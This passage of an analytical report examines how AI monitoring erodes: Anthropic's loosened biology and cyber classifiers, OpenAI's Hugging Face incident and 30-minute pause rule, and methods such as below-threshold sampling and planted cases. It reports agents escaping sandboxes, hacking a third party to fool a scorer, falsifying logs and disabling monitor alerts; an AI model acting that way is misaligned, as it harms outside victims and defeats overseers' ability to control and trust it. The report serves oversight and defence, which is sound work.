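The August change shows how hard it is to interpret a drop in fallbacks. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, created new training data and retrained it. Users could then ask about symptoms or laboratory results with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still caused a fallback, by then to the newer Opus 5.

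The Next Web reported the same 85% cut under the headline *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), which is less flattering than Anthropic's own. Anthropic's account supports both headlines, because the company says it both made the classifier better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones and moved the boundary to allow more requests.

Much of the 85% was probably easy to remove safely, since the first classifier blocked almost all biology. But "generally" could mean 99% recall or 80%, and Anthropic gave no figure for either version, so we cannot tell how much of the fall came from a better classifier and how much from a looser boundary.

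Anthropic provided better evidence for its September change to cyber safeguards. It reported recall as well as a drop in false positives, and its classifiers flagged essentially every harmful example in every category it meant to block. A large loss of recall is therefore unlikely, at least for requests like those in the test.

A test that a classifier passes completely can't show whether the classifier has become slightly worse, so a smaller loss on harder cases is still possible. Anthropic also chose the examples. For a separate test of requests to find vulnerabilities, it sampled traffic that its own probes had flagged, so the sample excluded any requests the probes had missed.

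Some of the September drop in fallbacks came from a change in what Anthropic allows. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic considers mainly useful to defenders, but still blocks searches of compiled programs, where attackers benefit more. The change may be sensible, but it reduces fallbacks without making the classifier more accurate. Anthropic did not publish how much of the 60% drop came from this change.

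The change had clear commercial reasons. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that interventions were a major complaint among developers, though it gives no recall figure. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Axios also lists 85% fewer biology interventions among the improvements in Fable 5.1. This figure probably describes the same August change, because Fable 5.1 launched with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

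Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports 55% fewer blocks overall in early testing, and says Anthropic gave assurances that the safeguards were as robust as before. Anthropic may well be right, but without a recall figure, the percentage doesn't show why the blocks fell.

Each percentage compares a version only with the previous one. If the percentages can be multiplied, Fable 5.2 blocks about 16% as many cyber requests as Fable 5 did before September (0.4 × 0.4), and about 9% as many biology requests as at launch (0.15 × 0.6). These are rough estimates, because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and users' requests also changed.

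A fall this large isn't necessarily threshold creep. Anthropic said at the start that the safeguards were too strict and that it would narrow them, whereas NASA began with a standard it believed in. For cyber requests, Anthropic also measured recall at one of the steps. But a plan to keep reducing false positives needs a stopping point, and customers will keep complaining about the blocks that remain. If Anthropic ran every new classifier on the same secret set of harmful requests, scored under its June definitions, it could see whether small losses of recall had added up to a large one.

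## The alerts before OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

OpenAI has described one failure of its internal monitoring in detail. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes three earlier occasions when staff noticed agents misbehaving. None led to an interruption of more than a few days.

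### Three warnings in six weeks

The agents worked in sandboxes that mostly had no direct access to the internet. They installed software from a shared internal service called Artifactory. In May, during a training run, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory.

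Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or report what it did about this.

The second warning came on 27 June, when a cybersecurity monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents try to find and exploit security flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation wasn't necessary. Agents had created administrator accounts for themselves on Artifactory the day before, but the responders apparently didn't find these.

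Late on 4 July, the agents crashed Artifactory by using it heavily. After an alert the next day, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route the agents had used and started a rebuilt version. This also wiped the message board, though that wasn't the purpose. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert during this period. On 9 July, the company's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but OpenAI doesn't report that this alerted anyone, and the agent then found another way to get online.

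Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials. OpenAI's agents were connected to the break-in on 20 July, through the investigation that followed.

The technical report concludes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published the same day, says they "should have".

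### What outside investigators found

OpenAI asked two research organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, far more than they could read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

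METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent more than 500 messages and files an hour on average, so a monitor for unusual activity on Artifactory would not have needed to be very sensitive to detect them.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to generate the answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got each answer. Impossible tasks probably contributed to the attack. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that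 none of its models had ever solved.

Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors receive. METR did not check this because it had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and verification was outside the scope of the investigation.

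METR's investigation covered what the agents did, but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned changes, so the main evidence about what OpenAI's staff noticed and decided is the company's own account. OpenAI set this scope and could remove non-public information from the published findings. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

### Why the evaluation continued

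OpenAI doesn't report why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June. Alert fatigue is an obvious possibility, but the technical report doesn't establish it, because it doesn't include the number of alerts the staff received or the number of people on call. The staff seem to have been paying attention, since they investigated the alert, traced it to the right evaluation and found the message board. They may still have been overloaded and settled for the first explanation that seemed good enough.

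*OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) describes another OpenAI monitor, which checked tens of millions of records of internal coding agents' work over five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day, and none at the highest severity level. Many of the moderate alerts came from deliberate tests. A team could easily handle that number, but the security tool that raised the June alert may have raised alerts far more often.

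A better explanation for June is that staff expected a cyber evaluation to look like an attack. If an agent that is supposed to be filling in a spreadsheet scans the network, something is probably wrong. Scans are much more common when thousands of agents have been told to find security flaws, so an alert about one is less informative, and the on-call staff had some reason to discount it.

But this reasoning doesn't cover what the responders found next, because OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, and the evaluation didn't require them to exchange messages or use Artifactory to move around the network. It also can't easily explain the lack of a reported response in May, when the activity OpenAI describes came from training runs on ordinary tasks. The evidence doesn't show that the June decision was normalization of deviance either, since OpenAI doesn't describe a series of decisions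 in which staff gradually accepted more deviation.

Of the possible causes, unclear ownership has the most support in the record. An internal team saw the message board in May, and responders found it again in June. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board in early July, or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The company then treated the takeover of Artifactory as a software security problem. It fixed the flaw, reported it to the software's developer and restarted the evaluations. The fix closed one route but did not address the agents' tendency to look for others.

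OpenAI admitted, when discussing another incident in which its agents edited a public wiki in May and June, that "historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," SiliconANGLE reports. (Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developers intended.) If the team that saw the message board in May considered it an interesting research finding, it may not have thought to report a security incident.

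OpenAI's planned changes also suggest that responsibility for handling misbehaving agents was unclear. The company wants clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These plans don't establish that unclear responsibility caused the incident, since a company may also fix weaknesses that played no part in it.

OpenAI may also have been reluctant to interrupt its work, but the evidence for this is weak. Artifactory had already crashed when staff took it offline on 5 July, so the decision caused little extra disruption, and evaluations resumed two days later. OpenAI may have restarted them quickly to avoid losing more time, or because staff thought they had fixed the problem. OpenAI says its later pauses in training came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but stopping one evaluation would have caused far less of both.

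Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. This fits the record better than the conclusion of Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. In June, the monitoring tool worked and responders understood much of what it found. Forlini's conclusion is true only of the days around the breach, when the company did not know what its agents were doing.

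Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might only have delayed the breach, because agents found a new way onto the internet within about a day of the restart in July. The warning in May was probably more valuable. OpenAI trained the model that led the attack while the first message board and the internet access were available. It later found that agents increasingly probed their environment during one of this model's training runs, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. If staff had stopped and repaired the training in May, the model might not have learned this behaviour so well.

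### Making a pause the default

In August, OpenAI introduced a rule for serious alerts from monitors that check a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons through a task. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, the system pages responders at any hour. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

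The new rule reverses the burden of proof. In June, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Now an activity stops unless responders can show within half an hour that the alert is false. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that the shuttle was not ready to fly.

Reversing the burden of proof makes sense if missing an escape is much worse than pausing needlessly, because even a small chance that the alert is real then justifies a pause. Responders will often be unable to rule out that chance in half an hour.

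The rule would probably have stopped the evaluation on 27 June if it had applied, since the responders had confirmed that the agents were using a message board. But it might not have applied, because OpenAI describes it as covering only the most severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, and the June alert came from a cybersecurity tool. Staff could also have called the alert false by arguing that agents in a cyber evaluation are supposed to behave like attackers. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to define a false alert as one where the agents stayed within the limits of their task.

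The rule also depends on people following it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says the flagged process is "immediately halted" when the 30 minutes run out, but OpenAI's technical report says only that the teams are "expected to" pause it. At the time, the company was still building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page.

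A prompt pause on 19 July could have prevented considerable damage inside OpenAI. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets. As The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out, these included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. If the 30-minute deadline had run from the alert, it would have passed about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

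Even a half-hour delay in responding to an alert can be too long. On 11 July, agents uploaded a file designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private information, and 29 minutes later they posted working Hugging Face credentials on the message board. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to stop an agent without waiting for a person.

### How many false alarms the rule could bear

A needless pause can interrupt an expensive training run, so the rule will be hard to maintain if severe alerts are often false. Suppose that one team answers every page, that pages arrive at random times, and that each takes the full 30 minutes to investigate. If the team can clear 90% of false alarms in that time, the remaining 10% lead to needless pauses:

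| False alarms per day | Needless pauses per week | Chance that another false alarm arrives during an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 10% |
| 10 | 7 | 19% |
| 20 | 14 | 34% |

If the team clears 90% of false alarms in time, one false alarm a day would cause a needless pause every ten days, which a company could probably tolerate. Ten a day would cause a needless pause every day, and almost one investigation in five would overlap with another alarm. The team would then have less time for each alarm and clear fewer in time. If the share it clears in time fell to 50%, there would be 35 needless pauses a week.

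To avoid this, the monitor has to be extremely accurate. If OpenAI's agents complete 200,000 tasks a day (30 million in five months), a monitor that raises a false severe alert on one task in 200,000 will produce one false alarm a day. At one in 20,000, it will produce ten. The earlier monitor of coding agents met the one-in-200,000 standard, since it raised no alerts of the highest severity in tens of millions of cases.

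Cyber evaluations will be harder to monitor, because permitted behaviour looks much more like misbehaviour. METR reports that the ExploitGym experiments begun on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 of them had behaved properly and the monitor had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of those, that evaluation alone would have produced 20 false alarms. A real incident could also overwhelm responders if several hundred agents each set off an alert, so the system needs to group related alerts.

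If the pauses became too frequent, OpenAI could classify fewer alerts as severe, or responders could accept weaker evidence that an alert was false. Either would reduce pauses without changing the written rule. Outsiders would probably not notice, because OpenAI's report doesn't give the threshold for a severe alert or the monitor's false positive rate.

OpenAI already has a financial reason to economise on monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is absorbing this cost rather than charging customers. The company is also preparing to sell shares to the public and doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030. These pressures don't show that it has weakened the monitoring, and accepting such a high cost suggests that it currently takes monitoring seriously.

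### OpenAI's claim that it would have had a warning

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have detected the agents' activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The older version covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the evaluations that led to the incident. Like TD Bank's software, it could not flag activity it never checked, so extending it to evaluations was a clear improvement.

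The claim about an earlier page is harder to assess because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. A monitor should do well on a case its developers used to improve it, so this result doesn't show how well it would detect a different kind of escape. OpenAI also did not report how many false alarms the same settings would have produced. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide to a related monitor for customers, warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

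In October, OpenAI made this claim more specific. According to ANI's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, a simulation suggested that the upgraded system could have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. But according to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. So the simulation probably counts from a later escape, or uses an earlier moment as the start of the breach.

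OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the evaluation continue. Another alert a day or so before the breach would have helped only if someone had acted on it, so OpenAI's claim depends on the 30-minute rule as much as on the monitor.

### The September escape and later pauses

The first publicly known test of the new procedure came on 20 September. An internal research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network controls and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone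 stopped it by hand.

The monitor raised the alert quickly, which supports OpenAI's view that its detection had improved. If the alert was severe enough for the rule to apply, the response took about two hours longer than the rule allows. TechSpot doesn't explain why nobody stopped the run sooner. The responder may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. If so, having that backup made the responder less likely to act. ANI's later account of the new monitoring mentions the quick alert and the three-minute response, but not the failed shutdown or the delay.

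OpenAI then went much further than the rule required. It paused training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools, and said the model involved would not resume training. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts this as the company's second halt in three months. The first came after the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI stopped work on the model that led the attack and paused some training of its newest models for two weeks.

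OpenAI announced the September pause on the 25th, shortly after disclosing that agents had done more than they were asked to on US government websites during the summer. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. According to ANI, the pause lasted 11 days and training resumed on 1 October, which implies that the pause began around the day of the escape.

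This is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to accept an expensive pause after a real escape. But politicians and the press were putting heavy pressure on the company at the time, which may have made continuing look worse than stopping. A harder test of the rule would be a series of false alarms that repeatedly interrupted important training runs while nobody outside the company was watching.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing two internal coding tasks had weakened a monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The 30-minute rule can't help if agents stop an alert from reaching a person. A fall in alerts could also mean either that agents are behaving better or that they have interfered with the monitor.

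By the end of October, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and to every evaluation and reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) involving models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. This closes the gap that left the July evaluations unmonitored, but it also creates many more opportunities for false alarms. ANI's report gives no figures for how often monitors now page responders, how many of those pages are false alarms or how often staff pause a run in response.

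## What the cases share, and how to tell retuning from erosion

As OpenAI extends its monitoring, it will get more alerts and will eventually have to decide whether all of them are worth keeping. Hospitals, banks and Anthropic have already faced that decision. Some checked what they would lose before they relaxed a monitor. Others didn't know what they would lose, or knew and went ahead anyway, and their changes look the same on a dashboard, as a welcome fall in alerts.

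### The six cases compared

The four responses to too many alerts are raising the threshold, suppressing the monitor, approving without reading, and reclassifying the signal as normal. Several of the cases involve more than one:

| Case | Response | Who decided | Cost behind it | Did anyone measure misses? | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital alarms | Wider limits, suppression, slower reactions | Hospitals and individual nurses | Nurses' time | Partly in Boston and San Francisco; at Michigan, only later | Alarm counts, nurses' complaints and deaths |
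| Shuttle O-rings | Reclassifying damage as normal | NASA and Thiokol | Delayed flights | Partly, by inspecting joints after flights | The loss of Challenger |
| U.S. Bank | Caps that raised the threshold, suppression | Compliance managers | Hiring investigators | Yes, for some rules, until 2012 | A regulator's questions in 2014 |
| Permission prompts | Approving without reading, suppression | Individual users | Interruptions | Yes, with planted commands | Anthropic's usage data and tests |
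| Fallback classifiers | Looser boundaries as well as better classifiers | Anthropic and OpenAI | Customers' complaints | For some changes | Complaints about false positives; nobody has shown a loss of safety |
| Hugging Face incident | Unclear: staff investigated an alert but let the evaluation continue | On-call staff | Not disclosed | Not reported | Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's investigation |

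In the first five cases, the people or organisations that decided what to do about the warnings also bore the burden of them. The harm from a missed problem often fell on somebody else, such as a patient, an astronaut or a victim of crime. This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because many programmers bypass permission checks even though they risk their own files. Perhaps they do so because the interruptions are certain and a disaster is unlikely.

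U.S. Bank and Anthropic found misses by looking for them, whereas NASA and OpenAI learned how serious their problems were from the damage. But U.S. Bank left its caps in place, so measuring misses helps only if somebody has to act on the result.

The table can't show how often relaxing a monitor goes wrong, because three of the six cases became public only through an accident, a break-in or a prosecution. An operator that raised a threshold and found no harm would have less reason to publish, although the hospitals in Boston and San Francisco did.

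### Where the unsafe action gets lost

U.S. Bank's managers chose how many alerts to leave uninvestigated, while a programmer who clicks through her fiftieth request of the day has made no decision about oversight. Clearer requests and regular breaks might help the programmer, but they would not have helped the bank, because its investigators never received those alerts.

The bank needed more investigators, and its managers needed to admit the shortage. According to the Department of Justice, the officials who had run the programme discouraged their successors in 2012 from removing the caps. They claimed that the regulator knew about the bank's monitoring practices and had at least tacitly approved them.

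An operator has to find out where an unsafe action got through before choosing a remedy. If the monitor didn't flag it, the threshold may be too high, or the monitor may not cover that kind of action. If the monitor flagged it and a reviewer approved it, the reviewer may have been tired or lacked information. At OpenAI in June, the tool raised an alert and the responders found the agents' message board, but the evaluation continued. A rule about when to stop might have changed that, but it isn't clear that a lower threshold or a better-rested team would have.

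AI agents also differ from hospital patients in that they may adapt to the monitor. Widening the alarm limits doesn't change how a patient's heart beats, but money launderers do respond to thresholds. Some of the reports that U.S. Bank filed late concerned structuring, in which a customer splits up cash transactions to stay below the amount that a bank must report.

An AI agent can adapt within a task, by trying another route after a block, or during training, if the training rewards behaviour that gets past the monitor. Reid and colleagues' list of possible failures in multi-agent systems includes agents evading monitoring by hiding messages in innocent-looking text. Nobody knows how common such evasion will be in ordinary deployments, but the possibility affects how long a test result stays valid. If agents learn to keep their unsafe actions just under a new threshold, a sample from the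 week it was introduced will understate what the monitor misses six months later. Hospitals have a milder version of this problem, because their mix of patients can change, as it did during the pandemic.

### Why old and new figures can't be compared

Raising a threshold changes what the dashboard measures. The invented company had about 2,018 alerts a day before it raised its threshold and 412 afterwards. Suppose the number then climbs to 600 over several months. That is 46% more than just after the change but 70% fewer than before it. A manager looking at the whole year's chart would see a large improvement, even if the agents were behaving worse than before.

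The fallback rate has the same problem, as the changes to Anthropic's Fable classifiers showed, and disagreement between monitors can be even more misleading. None of the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI discussed so far tracks disagreement over time, so the example here is invented. The company runs two monitors on the same 100,000 actions a day and raises both thresholds:

| Per day | Before | After |
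|---|---|---|
| Actions flagged by monitor A | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Actions flagged by monitor B | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Actions flagged by both | 1,000 | 250 |
| Actions flagged by only one | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Disagreement | 8% | 2% |
| Unsafe actions by the agents | 20 | 20 |
| Unsafe actions flagged by neither | 1 | 6 |

The agents are as dangerous as before, but disagreement has fallen by three quarters because neither monitor now flags most of the disputed actions. If the company raised both thresholds until the monitors flagged nothing, disagreement would fall to zero. A team worried about a rise from 2% to 8% could therefore bring the figure back to 2% without learning why it had risen.

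To keep the figures comparable, the company can store every action's suspicion score and continue counting how many exceed the old threshold, including those that no longer raise alerts. In the example, disagreement at the old thresholds would still be 8%, and the company would notice if it later rose to 12%. This takes some storage and computing but none of the reviewers' time.

A fixed threshold is useful only while the monitor stays the same. After retraining, a score of 70 may no longer mean what it did, so the company has to run the old and new versions side by side on at least a sample of actions. The four health systems that tested Epic's new sepsis model did this by having the old one calculate scores silently. Claude Code's classifier gives no numerical score, so Anthropic would have to rerun the old instructions on a sample of actions.

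Even an unbroken series shows only whether the scores have changed. Someone has to examine actions that raised no alert to learn whether the scores are right.

### Sampling just below the threshold

After the change, the invented company's reviewers get 412 alerts a day and have time to review 500. They can use the other 88 reviews to check some of the 1,606 actions a day that the old threshold would have flagged and the new one doesn't. Six of the eight unsafe actions that the company now misses each day are among those 1,606.

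If the company picks 88 of the 1,606 actions at random, each of the six has about a 5.5% chance of being in the sample. Over a week there are 42 such misses, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 88 ÷ 1,606)⁴² ≈ 91%

If the company drew its 88 reviews from all 99,588 unflagged actions, the chance would be only about 5%. That pool would contain eight misses a day instead of six, but about 62 times as many actions.

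Both figures are based on the optimistic assumption that reviewers recognise every unsafe action they see. People in the baggage experiment missed 30% of targets when targets appeared 1% of the time, and unsafe actions would be rarer still, at about one in 270 of those sampled. With a 30% miss rate, the chance of finding anything in a week falls from 91% to about 81%. If reviewers recognised only 13.6% of unsafe actions, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, the chance would be about 27%.

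Experience may not prevent this. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A reviewer who made these assumptions could examine a harmful action closely and still approve it.

A week in which reviewers find nothing is weak evidence that the new threshold is safe. Even if reviewers recognize every miss they sample, there could still be up to nearly eight misses a day among the 1,606 actions, at the usual 95% confidence level. Four such weeks would lower that limit to about two a day. The company should decide in advance how long to sample and what result would make it lower the threshold again.

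Reviewers would probably catch more unsafe actions by reading the 88 with the highest scores than by reading a random sample. But the highest-scoring 88 are the most suspicious of the 1,606, so the company would learn little about the rest. It can use the 88 reviews to catch as many unsafe actions as possible, use them to learn how many it misses, or divide them between the two.

Rising alert volume also threatens the sampling. A 21% increase, from 412 to 500 alerts a day, leaves no spare reviews for sampling just when the company most needs to know what has changed. It can prevent this by reserving the 88 reviews for sampling and treating its capacity for ordinary alerts as 412.

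Sampling near the threshold also can't find misses far below it. Two of the company's eight daily misses scored below even the old threshold and are hidden among nearly 98,000 other actions. If reviewers spent all 88 spare reviews a day there, they would find one about every 18 months. Like U.S. Bank's below-threshold testing, the method also doesn't cover activity that the monitor never scores.

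### Planting known cases

An operator can get around this rarity by planting unsafe actions and counting how many the monitor and the reviewers catch. Many airports use a version of this called threat image projection. Software inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items into the scans of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows her whether it planted one.

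In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied four years of records from a European airport. The software had shown 728 screeners about 1.2 million planted images, which appeared in 2.9% of bags. To find out whether screeners' scores on these images reflected their ability to catch real threats, the researchers compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray.

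Screeners who detected more planted images also did better in the covert tests. A screener one standard deviation above average on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that planted cases can distinguish stronger reviewers from weaker ones, though it is from a single airport.

Planted cases are less useful for measuring what share of real threats a reviewer catches. The screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than on planted images. Some planted images look artificial. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners judged that 34% of a sample of images contained visible artifacts or showed an unrealistic scenario.

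The average score on planted images also rose to about 90% over the four years. Screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport may have replaced as few as 10% of them each year. Buser and colleagues could not tell which. They recommend replacing the easiest images when scores approach 90%, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't distinguish one screener from another.

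The number of planted cases matters if the results have consequences for individual reviewers. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 images per screener before real differences between people accounted for 70% of the variation in scores, with the rest due to chance. For decisions such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 80%, which took between 159 and 324 images per screener, depending on the period.

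If the invented company had five reviewers and planted 12 unsafe actions a day among their alerts, about the same proportion as at the airport, each reviewer would see 100 of them in six weeks. The planted actions would take up 12 of the company's 88 spare reviews a day, and somebody would have to keep writing new ones.

Testing the monitor takes much less human time, because no one needs to read the planted actions. If the company ran 1,000 of them through the monitor and it flagged 600, the true recall for actions of that kind would probably be between 57% and 63%. The company could also plant actions in places it suspects the monitor doesn't cover, such as edits to files inside a project, which could reveal gaps that below-threshold sampling can't.

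Planted cases can also provide figures for a claim that outsiders would otherwise have to take on trust. Anthropic employee Cat Wu told Willison in a public interview that auto mode was far safer than the average human reviewer for the main categories of risk. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, published after the interview, gave figures for both auto mode and human reviewers.

The main weakness is that an operator can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour it has thought of. An agent that adapts to the monitor will tend to do something else. Developers may also train a monitor on the same examples they use to test it, which makes its recall look better than it is.

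Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the software reports that it planted nothing. The researchers also recommend covert tests, partly because these check other steps, such as searching a bag by hand. For an AI company, the equivalent is a drill that runs from a staged escape to the shutdown of the agents. Such a drill might have revealed the fault in the automatic shutdown that failed at OpenAI in September.

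### Recording why an alarm changed

Oil refineries and chemical plants have long lists of control-room alarms. The International Society of Automation's ISA-18.2 and the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), are closely related standards for managing them.

Under both standards, an alarm needs a reason to exist. According to ISA, staff considering an alarm or a change to one compare it systematically with the plant's "alarm philosophy", a document that sets out the principles for its alarms. The IEC standard covers written justifications, alarm limits, the removal of unnecessary alarms, suppression logic, change management, and audits. An earlier edition also lists shelving, or temporarily silencing an alarm, among the practices a plant should control.

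The standards address missing alarms as well as excessive ones. Siemens (2021), which sells control systems and so has a commercial interest in the subject, links two disasters to alarms that did not alert operators. An explosion at a refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, and a fire at the Buncefield oil depot in Britain caused $1.6 billion in losses.

An operator of AI agents could adopt the same practice. Before raising its threshold, the invented company would record the old and new values, the reason for the change, the expected number of extra misses, the approver and a date for checking the result. This would make threshold creep easier to notice, because someone asked to approve a fifth small increase could see the original threshold and the previous four increases, and judge the total change.

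The main drawback is delay. A hospital ward or an on-call team facing a sudden surge of false alarms can't wait for a committee to meet, so the operator needs an emergency procedure. It could let staff silence an alert for a fixed number of hours, after which the alert returns unless someone with authority extends the silence. The operator should also make it easier to add an alert than to remove one, or staff may leave gaps in the monitoring to avoid the paperwork.

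Engineers at a plant can calculate how long a tank will take to overflow from the level that sets off its alarm. A suspicion score of 80 has no such physical meaning by itself, so an AI company's written justification for a threshold is only as good as its measurements of what the monitor misses at that threshold.

A signature or written record also doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the reasoning. NASA signed waivers for the O-rings, and U.S. Bank's minutes recorded a false reason for ending its tests. The OCC found in 2008 that the bank had not validated its monitoring software, and in 2010 that the person who had since validated it was not independent, because he was responsible for running it.

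The bank responded by having the software's manager write the validation and a colleague sign it. The manager assured the colleague that signing did not mean he was validating anything. He also wrote that a regulator might one day force the bank to hire outside auditors, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars, but "[u]ntil we are forced to go there . . . you are sufficient".

People may also stop writing things down. According to FinCEN, the bank's new anti-money laundering officer emailed a superior in 2012 about its failure to monitor certain money transfers, and the superior dismissed the concern and reprimanded him for putting it in an email. Recorded approval therefore works best when the approver doesn't benefit from the lower workload and can see the raw results of sampling and seeded tests.

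### Indicators that can prove a claim wrong

A written approval records what the operator believed on the day of the change. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires developers to keep checking whether such beliefs are still true. It calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

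The developer then attaches safety performance indicators to the claims in the safety case. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to respond, which can range from slowing the vehicles down to taking the whole fleet off the road.

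The alert rate on an ordinary dashboard is not an indicator in this sense, because no particular value would prove anyone wrong. The invented company could turn its below-threshold sampling into one. It would claim that the new threshold lets through no more than six extra unsafe actions a day. If that is true and reviewers recognise what they see, they should find about 2.3 unsafe actions in an average week of sampling. The company then decides how many finds in a week would show that the claim is false:

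| Limit on finds per week | Chance of a false alarm in a week | Chance of noticing within a week that misses have tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | About 20% | About 92% |
| 6 or more | About 3% | About 69% |

The indicator therefore involves the same compromise as the monitor. With a limit of four, the company would wrongly doubt its threshold about ten times a year. With a limit of six, it would do so once or twice a year but would be slower to notice a real change.

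An indicator can also look fine when the claim is false. In the example, this would happen if the agents' new unsafe actions all scored below the sampled range, or if tired reviewers failed to recognise them. Ratiu and colleagues make this point in general terms and note that developers can attach indicators to only some of the claims in a large safety case.

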